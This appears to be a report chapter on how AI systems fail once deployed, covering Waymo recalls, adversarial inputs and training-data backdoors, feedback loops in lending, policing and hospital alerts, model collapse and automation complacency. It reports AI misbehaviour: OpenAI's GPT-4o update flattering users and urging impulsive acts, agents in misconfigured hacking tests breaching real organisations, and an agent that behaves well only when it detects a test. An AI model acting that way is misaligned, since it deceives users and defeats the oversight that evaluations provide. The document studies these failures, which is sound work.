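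At 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo taxi in Austin stopped for a school bus that was loading children. According to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, the car sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out.

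The update may well have fixed the fault described in the recall, since this car waited and asked for help. The violation happened because a person gave it the wrong answer. Peña's comparison with human drivers may be right too, because five other vehicles passed the same bus during the same stop. But a parent in Austin expects cars to obey the law, so a comparison with drivers who break it does little to reassure them.

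In November 2026 NHTSA opened a query covering 2,895 vehicles into whether the remedy had worked. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes the agency's reason, that "a majority of incidents" occurred after the date of the remedy. Incidents therefore continued after the update, but it may still have reduced their rate. The faulty software was widely deployed for only about two months, while almost a year had passed since the update, so with the same amount of driving each month, even a rate one fifth as high would have produced more incidents in total. In The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, Waymo points to significant improvements and says that it has received no citations since March 2026, though that period includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run.

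### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo taxi came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. The car detected water that might be too deep to drive through, slowed down and kept going, Waymo reports in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The recall covered 3,791 vehicles, and Waymo described the defect as affecting higher-speed roads. The car may have kept going because stopping in a fast lane is also dangerous, but Waymo gives no reason in the filing.

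The car's sensors detected the water, but the car responded to it wrongly. It would still have passed a test of how well it detects water.

On the same day, Waymo narrowed its ODD, using weather-related controls and changes to the cars' maps to exclude more of the times and places with a high risk of flooding on faster roads. It was still developing a final remedy when it filed the report in May. According to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas that month because its cars were still entering flooded streets. To exclude floods from an ODD, someone has to predict where the water will be, and a sudden storm can flood a street that nobody had marked as risky.

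### Construction zones and closed lanes on freeways

Waymo began offering driverless freeway rides to the public in November 2025, in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix. Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* quotes co-chief executive Tekedra Mawakana as saying at the time that on freeways "the edge cases are different". An engineering director said that construction and police activity can be different there too. Waymo therefore knew the general kinds of situation that would later cause trouble.

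Waymo's cars drove into freeway construction zones 13 times in April and May 2026, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). In Phoenix, one car on 11 April and five on 19 April failed to recognise ramp-closure signs and drove past them into construction zones planned in advance. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures that included better awareness of closures. On 18 May, after those measures were in place, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. Waymo says the software may have failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both. A passenger who rode through a construction zone that month told CBS News that there were signs and lights, and that the car "sped up".

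Twelve of the 13 entries happened on two days. When human drivers misread a set of cones, they do so more or less independently, and others behind them often get it right. Waymo's cars run the same software, so if one misreads the cones, the next probably will too. The number of entries is therefore a poor guide to the number of different situations the engineers had missed, which may have been only two or three.

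Waymo stopped freeway driving again and recalled 3,871 vehicles to update their software. The update was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them more weight against other hazards, and slow the car when it might be in one. Waymo also made it easier for remote staff to help a car that had entered a zone. It began resuming freeway driving on 25 June, and every driverless car had the update by 29 June.

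The remedy did not keep Waymo's cars out of closed freeway lanes. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that the company's next filing lists eight such cases between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. On 5 November, three cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco.

The next day, a Waymo taxi tried to pass California Highway Patrol officers who were holding back traffic on Interstate 280 to clear debris from the road. Police1's *Driverless Waymo tries to pass CHP traffic break* reports that several officers had to block it with their vehicles before it stayed back with the other traffic. Such a "traffic break", in which patrol cars zigzag across the lanes with their lights on, can confuse people too. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan recalls being confused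 by his first one after moving to California, but he slowed down and stayed behind the police. Although he had never learned a rule for traffic breaks, he understood from the police cars swerving in front of him that the officers probably didn't want him to overtake.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from all the state's freeways on 11 November, both for testing and for carrying passengers. It called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly entered construction zones where people were working. According to CBS News, the department complained that this had happened despite the corrective actions after May. The ban will last until Waymo shows the department that it has fixed the problem. Waymo replied that the encounters on Route 101 caused no injuries or collisions, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo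 autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. The company also suspended freeway driving in its other markets, but its cars continued to run on ordinary streets.

On 19 November Waymo filed a recall of 4,488 vehicles, apparently its whole driverless fleet, over driving in closed freeway lanes. Waymo says that in unusual circumstances a car may enter a closed lane and continue along it, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. That description does not include what the cars detected. At the end of November, Waymo still had no remedy other than keeping the cars off freeways.

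The June recall was about construction zones and the November one about closed lanes. Either these are different scenarios and Waymo discovered the second after fixing the first, or they are the same scenario and the June fix failed. ISO 21448 doesn't settle this, because engineers decide how broadly to describe a scenario. "Construction on a freeway" was known before the first passenger boarded, but a particular arrangement of cones at a particular exit remains unknown until a car reaches it. Developers who use broad descriptions will overestimate how much they have covered. The DMV took the broad view, which seems right for a safety regulator, because a car in a closed lane is equally dangerous to a road worker however engineers describe the scenario.

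### An officer's signal

Waymo filed another recall on the same day, again for 4,488 vehicles, after a collision on 8 May 2026 at an intersection where police were directing traffic by hand. According to the summary of the filing in AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, an officer signalled the car to stop, and it did. Cross-traffic then briefly hid the officer from the car's sensors. The intersection looked clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that emerged from behind a large obstruction.

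A human driver knows that an officer's order to stop still applies when a truck passes in front of the officer. The car's software apparently treated the order as valid only while the officer was visible. Tests on single moments would not have exposed this. The software could correctly stop when an officer signalled stop, and correctly go when the intersection was clear and no officer was in view, but still fail when the second situation followed the first.

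Waymo began sending out an update for hand signals at intersections in mid-September, four months after the crash, and finished on 6 November. At the end of November it was still too early to say whether the fix would hold. The car that tried to pass the Highway Patrol did so on the day Waymo completed the update, but that incident involved moving patrol cars on a freeway, which is a different situation from the one the update was for.

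### How Waymo explains the recalls

A Waymo spokesperson told Engadget that the company's recalls are "standard steps in our rigorous safety approach" as it moves into more complex environments (*Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*). The company also says its cars have far fewer serious crashes than human drivers.

Under ISO 21448, developers are expected to discover hazards in service and correct them. Waymo found the first school-bus case through its own monitoring, although the case had not led to a citation, and engineers traced the cause within weeks. Waymo updated its whole fleet in 12 days, much faster than anyone could retrain millions of human drivers.

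But the process depends on each discovery leading to a lasting fix, and the record on that is poor. Cars passed school buses after the school-bus update, entered flooded streets after the flood restriction and drove into closed lanes after the construction update. A low crash rate doesn't answer this concern, because it averages over all the driving so far, most of it ordinary and almost none of it in situations that nobody had foreseen. So far only the hand-signal recall has involved a collision, but a car that drives at speed into a closed lane may have been lucky that no one was standing there.

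### Inputs chosen by an adversary

Floods and roadworks don't seek out a car's weaknesses. An attacker does, and can then recreate the same weakness again and again.

The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023) recounts a well-known example in which researchers slightly altered a stop sign and caused an image classifier to identify it as a speed limit sign. A test on a million ordinary stop signs might never include one with those alterations, but an attacker needs only one pattern that works.

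The expected risk defined at the start averages over the inputs that occur naturally. With an attacker, the relevant figure is the average of the worst cases. Let A(x) be the set of inputs that the attacker can turn x into, such as all the ways of altering a particular sign:

$$R_{\text{adv}}(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\Bigl[\max_{x'\in A(x)}L(f(x'),y)\Bigr]$$

A classifier that misreads only one ordinary stop sign in 100,000 still has an error rate of 100% against a capable attacker if every stop sign has at least one alteration that fools it. The error rate under attack therefore cannot be worked out from the error rate on ordinary signs.

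The overall failure rate then depends on how often attacks occur. If a share a of all inputs comes from attackers, who succeed in a fraction s of their attempts, the failure rate is

$$R=(1-a)\,R_P(f)+a\,s$$

Suppose the system fails on 1 in 100,000 ordinary inputs. If attackers send 1 in every 1,000 inputs and half of their attempts succeed, the overall failure rate rises to about 51 in 100,000, and attacks cause about 50 of those 51 failures.

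Developers could use past records to estimate how often a system will meet bad weather. Such records are a weaker guide to attacks, because attackers act on what they stand to gain and what they have learned. A system may have gone a year without an attack because few people used it, or because nobody had yet published a method that works. Once a method is published, attacks can increase within days. Better defences also change what attackers try next, so even a good record of past attacks may not predict future ones. The National Academies committee expected attacks on AI to evolve as rapidly as attacks on computer networks did in the early 2000s.

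Some attacks begin before deployment. An attacker who can tamper with the training data may plant a "backdoor", which makes the model misbehave only when a particular trigger appears, so the model passes any test that lacks the trigger. A committee that advised the US Air Force considers it intractable to test for every possible trigger. It recommends restricting access to data and models, having specialists play the attacker ("red-teaming"), and monitoring the system for poor performance while it runs. Testers can evaluate the monitor by staging an attack and checking whether the monitor detects it. Even if a red team finds nothing in a month, an attacker with a year may still succeed.

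For some models, mathematicians can prove that no input in A(x) changes the answer. Such a proof might show that changing every pixel of an image by up to 1% makes no difference. This protects against small changes, however clever the attacker. But the developers have to define A(x) first, and the proof does not apply to attacks they didn't think of. If A(x) allows only slight changes to each pixel, for example, it does not include a sticker that covers a tenth of a sign.

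### AI agents outside the environment their testers assumed

The people who set up a system can also be wrong about where it is running. This matters most for AI agents, which are language models that carry out multi-step tasks on computers. Developers test how well these agents can break into computer systems to learn how dangerous the models could be in the wrong hands. The targets are supposed to be practice machines that an agent can attack without harming anyone.

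On 30 July 2026 the AI company Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during tests of this kind, because the tests were misconfigured. Anadolu Agency reported that month that the incidents dated back to April and involved Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model. Malicious software from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems.

Waymo's cars met unusual conditions on the road. The agents were on the real internet, an ordinary environment, and the unusual thing was that their testers believed otherwise. Such a test is meant to have the agent break into a practice machine, but breaking into a company's computer is a serious harm. An evaluator who looked only at the agent's actions could not tell the two apart. The condition "all targets are practice machines" belonged in D, the conditions under which the tests were safe, but it was false.

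Developers could train agents to stop when a target looks real. This would help, but the model would have to detect that its situation differs from the one described to it, and the National Academies committee warned in 2023 that AI models cannot reliably detect unfamiliar data. Models have improved greatly since then, but an agent that can reliably tell a test from the real world might behave well only in tests. It is safer to check the environment before the agent starts, for example by having someone outside the test team confirm that the practice network has no connection to the internet. That check doesn't depend on the model's judgement, and it still works if the next model is much more capable.

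## Feedback: when a system changes the data it is judged by

Floods, roadworks and attackers change a system's conditions from outside, but a system can also change them itself. In a feedback effect, the system's outputs change its later inputs or its measured results. For example, warnings from the blood pressure model described earlier led clinicians to prevent some of the events it had predicted. Developers usually respond to changed data by retraining the model on recent records. If the model helped to produce those records, retraining may fix the problem, hide it or make it worse.

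### Performative prediction

*Performative Prediction*, by Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), calls predictions performative when they influence the outcomes they are about. The term comes from philosophy of language, where saying "I promise" is performative because saying it makes the promise. *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, a survey by Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), gives the example of a navigation app that recommends the fastest route after a concert. So many drivers take the route that it becomes congested and is no longer the fastest.

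Let θ stand for a model's parameters, the numbers that training sets. Perdomo and colleagues write D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from deploying the model with those parameters. The model's performative risk is its average loss on the data it brings about:

$$\text{PR}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta)}\,[\ell(z;\theta)]$$

Here z is a case together with its outcome, and ℓ is the loss. The expected risk defined at the start of this report averages over a fixed distribution P, so a better model has a lower average loss on the same cases. In performative risk, changing θ changes both the predictions and the cases.

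A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data it has produced gives the same model back:

$$\theta_{PS}=\arg\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta_{PS})}\,[\ell(z;\theta)]$$

Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable point if

$$\varepsilon<\frac{\gamma}{\beta}$$

The sensitivity ε limits how far the data can move when θ changes by one unit. The constant γ is the least the loss curves as θ changes, and β limits how quickly the loss's slope can change with θ or with the data. If two models are each retrained on the data they produce, the distance between them becomes at most εβ/γ times what it was. When that factor is below 1, repeated retraining shrinks the distance toward zero.

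Suppose a bank predicts that θ% of a group of borrowers will default, and charges the group more interest the higher θ is. At the lowest interest rate, 10% would default. Each point of predicted risk adds ε points through the extra interest, so the actual default rate averages 10 + εθ. Every year the bank sets θ to the latest average default rate. If ε is 0.5 and θ starts at zero, the next predictions are 10, 15, 17.5 and 18.75, and they approach 20. If ε is 1.1, they are 10, 21, 33.1 and 46.4, and they grow without limit, although a real default rate would stop at 100%. With squared error as the loss, γ and β are equal, so the theorem's condition is ε < 1.

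When θ has settled at 20, the bank's prediction is exactly right, so an auditor who compared predictions with outcomes would find nothing wrong. But half of the defaults happen only because of the interest the bank charges based on that prediction.

### What a stable point is worth

A stable model need not have the lowest performative risk. Perdomo and colleagues show this with a coin whose bias depends partly on the prediction. In one version of their example, the chance of some outcome in a group of people is 70% plus a fifth of the amount by which the model's prediction exceeds 50%. (A second group mirrors the first, with a 30% chance.) The stable model predicts 75% for the first group, and the outcome occurs 75% of the time. The model with the lowest squared error predicts 83%, and the outcome occurs about 77% of the time. Its predictions are further from the actual rates, but they make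 the outcome more lopsided and therefore easier to predict. A developer who minimised performative risk directly could gain by making people more predictable, which people rarely want a bank or a school to do.

Good calibration is no safeguard either. A model is calibrated if, for example, events to which it gives a 30% chance happen 30% of the time. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that a model can be calibrated on the outcomes it causes and still have the highest performative risk of all the models under consideration. *The Limitations of Model Retraining in the Face of Performativity* (2024) finds that retraining can lead to stable solutions that are drastically worse than the best available.

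Perdomo and colleagues also found that retraining can fail to converge if any one of the convergence result's assumptions is dropped. Many organisations break one of these assumptions by acting only when a score passes a threshold. A tiny change in the model can then move a person from no treatment to full treatment, and *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) notes that there may be no stable point. Even where one exists, nobody knows an efficient method for finding it when feedback is strong.

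Retraining is more likely to converge when the model cannot influence some of the data. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that if a share α of the data is unaffected, the factor by which differences shrink or grow is multiplied by 1 − α. Suppose ε is 1.1 but a fifth of the bank's borrowers have fixed interest rates. The overall default rate is then 10 + 0.88θ, and retraining converges to 83%. Convergence therefore does not mean that the bank's lending is sound.

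The basic theory also assumes that people respond only to the current model. *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (2020) points out that different groups learn about and adapt to a new lending rule at different speeds. The data can therefore keep shifting after a bank stops changing its model.

### Patrols and the crimes they find

A predictive policing program uses records of past crime to estimate where crime will happen next. Police patrol those places and add the crimes they discover to the records, while crimes they would have discovered elsewhere go unrecorded. The records therefore reflect where officers looked as well as where crime happened, but the program uses them as a measure of crime alone.

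In *To predict and serve?* (2016), Kristian Lum and William Isaac fed drug-crime records from Oakland, California, into the published algorithm of PredPol, a commercial program. The Markup (2021) reports that the algorithm would have disproportionately targeted Black and Latino neighbourhoods. Lum and Isaac compared the algorithm's predictions with a synthetic population of likely drug users, based on public health data. When they fed newly discovered crimes back into the algorithm, its predictions moved well away from the estimated pattern of drug use.

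PredPol has replied that its algorithm uses no data on race, but a program that uses only places and dates will still send officers back to wherever they made arrests before. A better objection is that the study involved no deployment. Oakland's police turned the technology down, according to the headline of Motherboard's *Minority Retort*, so the result shows only what the algorithm could do with such records.

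*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) explained the mechanism with an urn of coloured balls. Red balls stand for neighbourhood A and black for neighbourhood B, and the share of red balls is the program's estimate of A's share of crime. Each day someone draws a ball at random, and an officer patrols the matching neighbourhood. The ball is then put back, along with another of the same colour if the officer discovered a crime.

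If both neighbourhoods have the same crime rate, the share of red balls settles at a random value rather than at one half. That value depends on how many balls of each colour the urn held at the start and on the luck of the early draws. If A has a crime rate of 10% and B has one of 11%, every patrol goes to B in the long run.

That result is mathematically correct, but it would take a very long time to appear. With rates this close, an urn that started evenly balanced would typically need to grow to billions of times its starting number of balls before nine patrols in ten went to B. Over any realistic period, the starting records and early luck would matter far more than the one-point difference.

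The feedback loop runs faster if the program discards old data. Ensign and colleagues simulated two Oakland districts in which the estimated rates of drug use justified sending 56.7% of patrols to the busier one. They modeled the program as an urn that started with one ball for each past incident, 609 for one district and 379 for the other, and gave each ball a 1% chance of removal per round. Over 1,000 simulated days, the model came to send all patrols to the busier district. Crimes that residents report weaken the loop, since residents call the police whether or not a patrol is nearby. But when reported crimes and those found by patrols counted equally, the model still settled on the wrong share of patrols for each district.

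Ensign and colleagues propose discarding discovered crimes in proportion to how heavily police patrol a place. If 90% of patrols go to A, the program ignores 90% of the crimes discovered there and only 10% of those discovered in B. With equal crime rates, A and B then each contribute 9% of the original records (0.9 × 0.1 and 0.1 × 0.9), so the filtered data reflect the equal rates. In simulations with this change, PredPol's predictions fluctuated around the correct shares.

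In this example, the correction discards 82% of the discovered incidents. Importance weighting, which weights each incident by the inverse of the patrol rate, would keep them all, but the few incidents from B would have very large weights. Neither version works for a place that police never visit, so a department would have to send some patrols at random, including to places where it expects little crime. Both versions also assume that officers discover crime at its true rate wherever they go. If they stop and search people more readily in A, the corrected records will still overstate A's crime.

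Lenders and employers have the same gap in their data. A bank never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid, so if its model wrongly rejects a whole group, the bank's data won't show the mistake.

### Alerts that prevent what they predict

A hospital sees what happens to every patient it treats, but treatment changes the outcome. Suppose a model flags 100 patients whose risk of a dangerous complication is 40%, and treatment cuts that risk to 10%. The alerts then reduce the number of patients who have the complication from 40 to 10. The other 90 alerts look like false alarms, and a reviewer would think, as with the blood pressure model, that the model overestimates risk, here by a factor of four.

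Retraining can then undo the benefit. The new model predicts a 10% risk for similar patients, so it stops flagging them. If staff treat only patients who trigger an alert, the complications return, and the next round of retraining brings the alerts back. This loop never reaches a stable point because the alert threshold turns a modest change in the score into a complete change in treatment.

Vaid, Sawant and colleagues simulated such loops in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models* (2023), with data from 130,000 intensive care admissions. They tested what happens when a hospital retrains a model that predicts death, adds it after a model for acute kidney injury is already in use, or introduces both together. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) summarises the results:

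| Simulated scenario | Result |
|---|---|
| A hospital uses a mortality model and retrains it once | The model loses 9–39% of its specificity |
| A hospital uses a kidney injury model, then trains a new mortality model | The mortality model loses 8–15% of its specificity |
| A hospital introduces both models at the same time | Each reduces the other's effective accuracy by 1–28% |

*No Universally Effective Model-Updating Approach Available in ICU Setting* (Gotkine, 2023) reports that the researchers held sensitivity at 90% in the retraining scenario, so the retrained model still caught nine in ten deaths but raised more false alarms. In the scenario with two models in sequence, if the kidney model saves lives, the records will include more patients who had alarming test results and survived. A mortality model trained on those records will underestimate how dangerous such results are. In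 Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, Vaid calls this a "model-eat-model world". The problem matters most for hospitals that buy from several suppliers, because the mortality model's developer might not know that the kidney model exists. The size of the effect in real hospitals remains unclear because it depends on how often clinicians act on alerts and how well the treatments work, both of which the researchers had to assume.

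A model can also do harm while its measured performance improves. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that gives palliative radiotherapy to all patients with end-stage cancer. To spare some of them the side effects, the hospital decides to treat only those for whom a model predicts the longest survival. The model correctly predicts shorter survival for patients with fast-growing tumours. But these tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withdraws treatment from the patients who benefit most.

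With invented numbers, and equally many patients in each group, six-month survival might change like this:

| | Everyone treated | Only slow-growing tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Survival with slow-growing tumours | 60% | 60% |
| Survival with fast-growing tumours | 40% | 20% |
| Area under the curve | 60% | 71% |

A fifth of the patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner because of the new policy. These deaths, which the model's predictions helped cause, appear to confirm those predictions and make the model look better at telling survivors from non-survivors.

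van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove a result about calibration. If a model is calibrated on the old records and is still calibrated once staff use it to decide on treatment, then either it changed nobody's treatment or it changed treatment only where treatment makes no difference. A useful model must therefore lose some calibration. The theorem covers a simplified case in which the hospital used to treat either everyone or no one, but the logic is hard to escape: a model that predicts risk under the old treatment cannot stay right about patients whose treatment has changed for the better.

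When a system changes the data it is judged by, a falling score is ambiguous. Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest that poor results, such as those Michigan found for the Epic sepsis model, could reflect either a weak model or successful treatment. A weak model is the more likely explanation for Epic, because the first version also did worse than the second when it ran silently and could not have changed anyone's care.

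### Holdouts, logs and causal estimates

To judge an alert, a hospital needs to know what would have happened without it. The most direct way to find out is a randomised holdout, in which the model scores every patient but staff do not see the scores for a randomly chosen group. Outcomes in that group show whether the predictions were right, and the difference in outcomes between the two groups shows whether the alerts help.

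van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend randomising by caregiver, so that some clinicians have access to the model and others do not. This avoids asking one nurse to respond to alerts for some patients and forget what she has learned from them when she treats the rest. The drawback is that patients of the same clinician tend to have similar outcomes, so the trial needs more patients for the same precision.

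Holdouts can harm or kill people. Suppose the hospital above flags 1,000 patients a year and withholds 5% of the alerts. Of those 50 patients, 20 have the complication instead of 5. The hospital estimates that the untreated risk is 40%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 26% to 55%. Withholding half of the alerts would narrow the interval to about 36% to 44%, but it would cause 150 extra complications instead of 15.

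These figures assume that the hospital already knows the treatment works. Before it knows, the patients in the holdout may be better off than those treated, as they would be in the radiotherapy example. A holdout is therefore easiest to defend at launch, when the benefit is uncertain, and becomes harder to defend as evidence of a benefit grows. Hospitals can also run a model silently before launch, which withholds nothing patients would otherwise have had. But a silent trial measures the untreated risk only once, and that risk can change.

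ACP Internist reports that Vaid and colleagues want hospitals to record how and when predictions influence decisions, because most proposed remedies need this information. At a minimum, the log would include the score, when a clinician saw it, and the treatment that followed. Staff would have to enter some of this by hand, and a clinician may not know whether she would have given antibiotics without seeing the score.

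Even a perfect log does not show the untreated risk, because clinicians choose whom to treat. Suppose that, of 100 flagged patients, they treat the 80 who look worst, whose untreated risk is 45%, and leave the other 20, whose risk is 20%. The average untreated risk for all 100 is 40%, as the model predicted. An evaluator who looked only at the untreated patients would see 20% and again conclude that the model overestimates the risk.

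Statisticians can correct for this if the record contains the reasons for treatment and if some similar patients went untreated. In practice, a nurse may act on how a patient looks, which no one writes down. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) treats deployment as a causal intervention and studies cases in which the prediction affects the outcome. To learn from its log how the outcome depends on both the patient's data and the score that staff saw, a hospital needs some variation in scores that does not come from the patient's data. A fixed model always gives the same record the same score, so this variation must come from elsewhere, such as a change of model version or a small amount of randomisation. Causal estimates can reduce the size of a holdout, but they seldom make it unnecessary.

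### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Developers can measure an effect reliably by randomising, but they still have to work out whether it is the right thing to measure. OpenAI ran into this problem with GPT-4o, the language model that then powered its chatbot ChatGPT. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes responses, reward signals rate them, and training makes highly rated responses more likely. For one update, OpenAI added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that users sometimes prefer more agreeable responses, and that the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. The updated model flattered users, validated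 their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

In this loop, developers train the system on users' ratings, its answers become more agreeable, and users approve of them more. Developers then misread the approval as a sign that the answers are more helpful.

The update had done well in OpenAI's standard evaluations, though none specifically measured sycophancy. OpenAI had also given the model to a small share of users and compared their reactions with those of other users, and the people who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the evaluations and user reactions.

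The user test could not have resolved the question, because it measured user approval, which had caused the problem in the first place. Suppose users approve of 70% of flattering answers and 60% of candid ones. A test on a million users would measure that difference more precisely than a test on a thousand, but the flattering model would score higher in both. The expert testers were more useful because their judgement did not depend on whether users enjoyed the answers.

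OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. A fast rollback limits this kind of damage, but only when the fault is obvious. A model only slightly more flattering than the previous version might have stayed in place for months, while users grew used to it and checked its answers less.

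OpenAI's explanation is plausible but unproven. The company calls its findings an early assessment, and it changed several things at once, including how the model uses its memory of past conversations. Nobody outside the company can tell how much the thumbs-up data contributed. OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy before each launch, and to block a launch over qualitative concerns even when the user tests look good. That policy would have stopped this update, but its effect on future launches depends on how seriously OpenAI takes the concerns of a few testers when approval figures are high.

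Willison quotes OpenAI's first account, in which the company admits that it "focused too much on short-term feedback". Asking people weeks later whether they were still glad of the advice would be a better measure. But their answers would come long after a company wants to launch, and many users would never reply.

### Models trained on their own output

Language models learn from text that people have published, and a growing share of that text comes from language models. Shumailov and colleagues warned in 2024 of model collapse, which *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) describes as a gradual loss of performance when developers repeatedly train generative models on the output of earlier ones. A model trained on real text produces imitations, which the next model learns from as if they were real.

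When models learn from text written by earlier models, rare things disappear first. Suppose one text in a thousand mentions a rare disease, and each new model learns from 1,000 texts that the previous model wrote. Even if every model reproduces the frequencies in its training data perfectly, there is a 37% chance that the first batch doesn't mention the disease. Once it is missing, no later model can bring it back. After ten generations, the chance that it has vanished is about 84%.

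In this example, each generation's data replaces the previous generation's. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) argues that developers are more likely to add new data to what they already have, and finds that collapse does not occur if they keep the real data and let synthetic data accumulate alongside it.

A simple calculation shows why. Suppose each "model" is just an estimate of an average, based on n measurements, and the first model's expected squared error is σ²/n. If each new model uses only n values generated by the previous model, it inherits all of the previous error and adds σ²/n of its own. After k generations the error is kσ²/n, which grows without limit. If the data accumulate, the k-th batch makes up only 1/k of the total, so its random error shifts the estimate only 1/k as far and adds only 1/k² as much squared error:

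$$\text{replace: } \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,k\qquad\qquad \text{accumulate: } \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left(1+\frac14+\frac19+\dots+\frac1{k^2}\right)<1.65\,\frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

After ten generations, the error is 10 times that of the first model if each generation's data replace the earlier data, and 1.55 times if they are added to them. The real data prevent collapse even though they make up only a tenth of the total by then.

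But 1.55 is still more than 1, so the tenth model is worse than the first, which was trained only on real data. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) argues that accumulation in general can make the final model worse than one trained only on real data, because so much synthetic data enters training. It describes an alternative in which developers add only the latest model's output to the real data, which avoids collapse if the synthetic share is small. In other approaches, developers add fresh real data in every round. The reply to Shumailov and colleagues therefore refutes the claim that collapse is inevitable, but it doesn't show that training on model output is harmless.

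The experiments also differ from the web in how synthetic text enters the data. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* sampled synthetic text directly from the previous model and left human filtering for later work. People who publish a chatbot's answers usually pick the ones they like. This selection may remove errors, but it may also favour agreeable answers, as the thumbs-up button did.

Keeping the original data helps less as the data age. An archive of text from 2022 contains nothing about the events of 2026, and text collected from the web in 2026 includes an unknown share of model output. Developers who want current text written by people have to record where each text came from when they collect it, or pay people to write new text.

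## How people come to rely on a system, and how trust is lost

A system can also change how well people check it. In the approval example near the start, the sepsis model was allowed to miss 9 cases in 100 because staff would catch two thirds of them. If staff come to trust the model and catch only one third, 6 cases in 100 go undetected instead of 3. The model is no worse, so a test of the model alone would not reveal the problem.

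### Misuse and disuse

Parasuraman and Riley, in *Humans and Automation*, a 1997 review, call over-reliance on automation "misuse" and link it to poor monitoring and biased decisions. "Disuse" is the opposite mistake of rejecting a system that could have helped. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, describe misuse as relying on a system after inadvertently violating an assumption it depends on. A nurse makes this mistake by accepting a score from a model for adults for the fourteen-year-old in the earlier example. Calibrated trust avoids both misuse and disuse. Lee and See argue that trust guides people's reliance when a system is too complex to understand fully, as is usual with machine learning.

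The same person can rely on a system too much in one way (misuse) and too little in another (disuse). At Michigan, the first version of Epic's sepsis model missed most cases, and most of its alerts were false. A nurse who took the absence of an alert to mean that a patient was safe was misusing the model. If she also gave its alerts little weight, that was disuse only to the extent that the alerts were useful.

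People can defer to a system even when they have evidence against its output. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* calls this automation bias. A doctor shows this bias if she sees that a patient is feverish and confused but delays treatment because the system's risk score is low. Telling her to pay more attention would not help, because she has already seen the symptoms.

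### Rare failures and the Tempe crash

Someone who monitors a machine learns from experience how often they need to step in. Watching is obviously worthwhile when the machine fails every ten minutes. But if it fails once a year, the person can look away many times without consequence, and each time makes the next a little easier, so they probably won't be watching when it fails.

The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) cites research which found that people are worse at detecting failures in systems that rarely fail. The report calls this "automation complacency". Researchers have found it in simulated industrial monitoring, air traffic control and aviation crashes, and the NTSB found it in the grounding of a passenger ship.

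On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with an operator behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. Its sensors first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her at various times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, but never as a pedestrian, because its developers had not allowed for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the record of her earlier movements, so it could not predict her path.

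About 1.2 seconds before impact, the automated driving system in an Uber car determined that a collision was imminent. Uber had designed the system to wait one second before responding, to reduce false alarms and let the operator take control. Uber had also designed it not to use emergency braking if that would make a crash less severe but not prevent it. An alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, and the car hit a woman at 39 mph.

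The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards the phone, and looked down 23 times in the last three minutes before the crash. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond, probably enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

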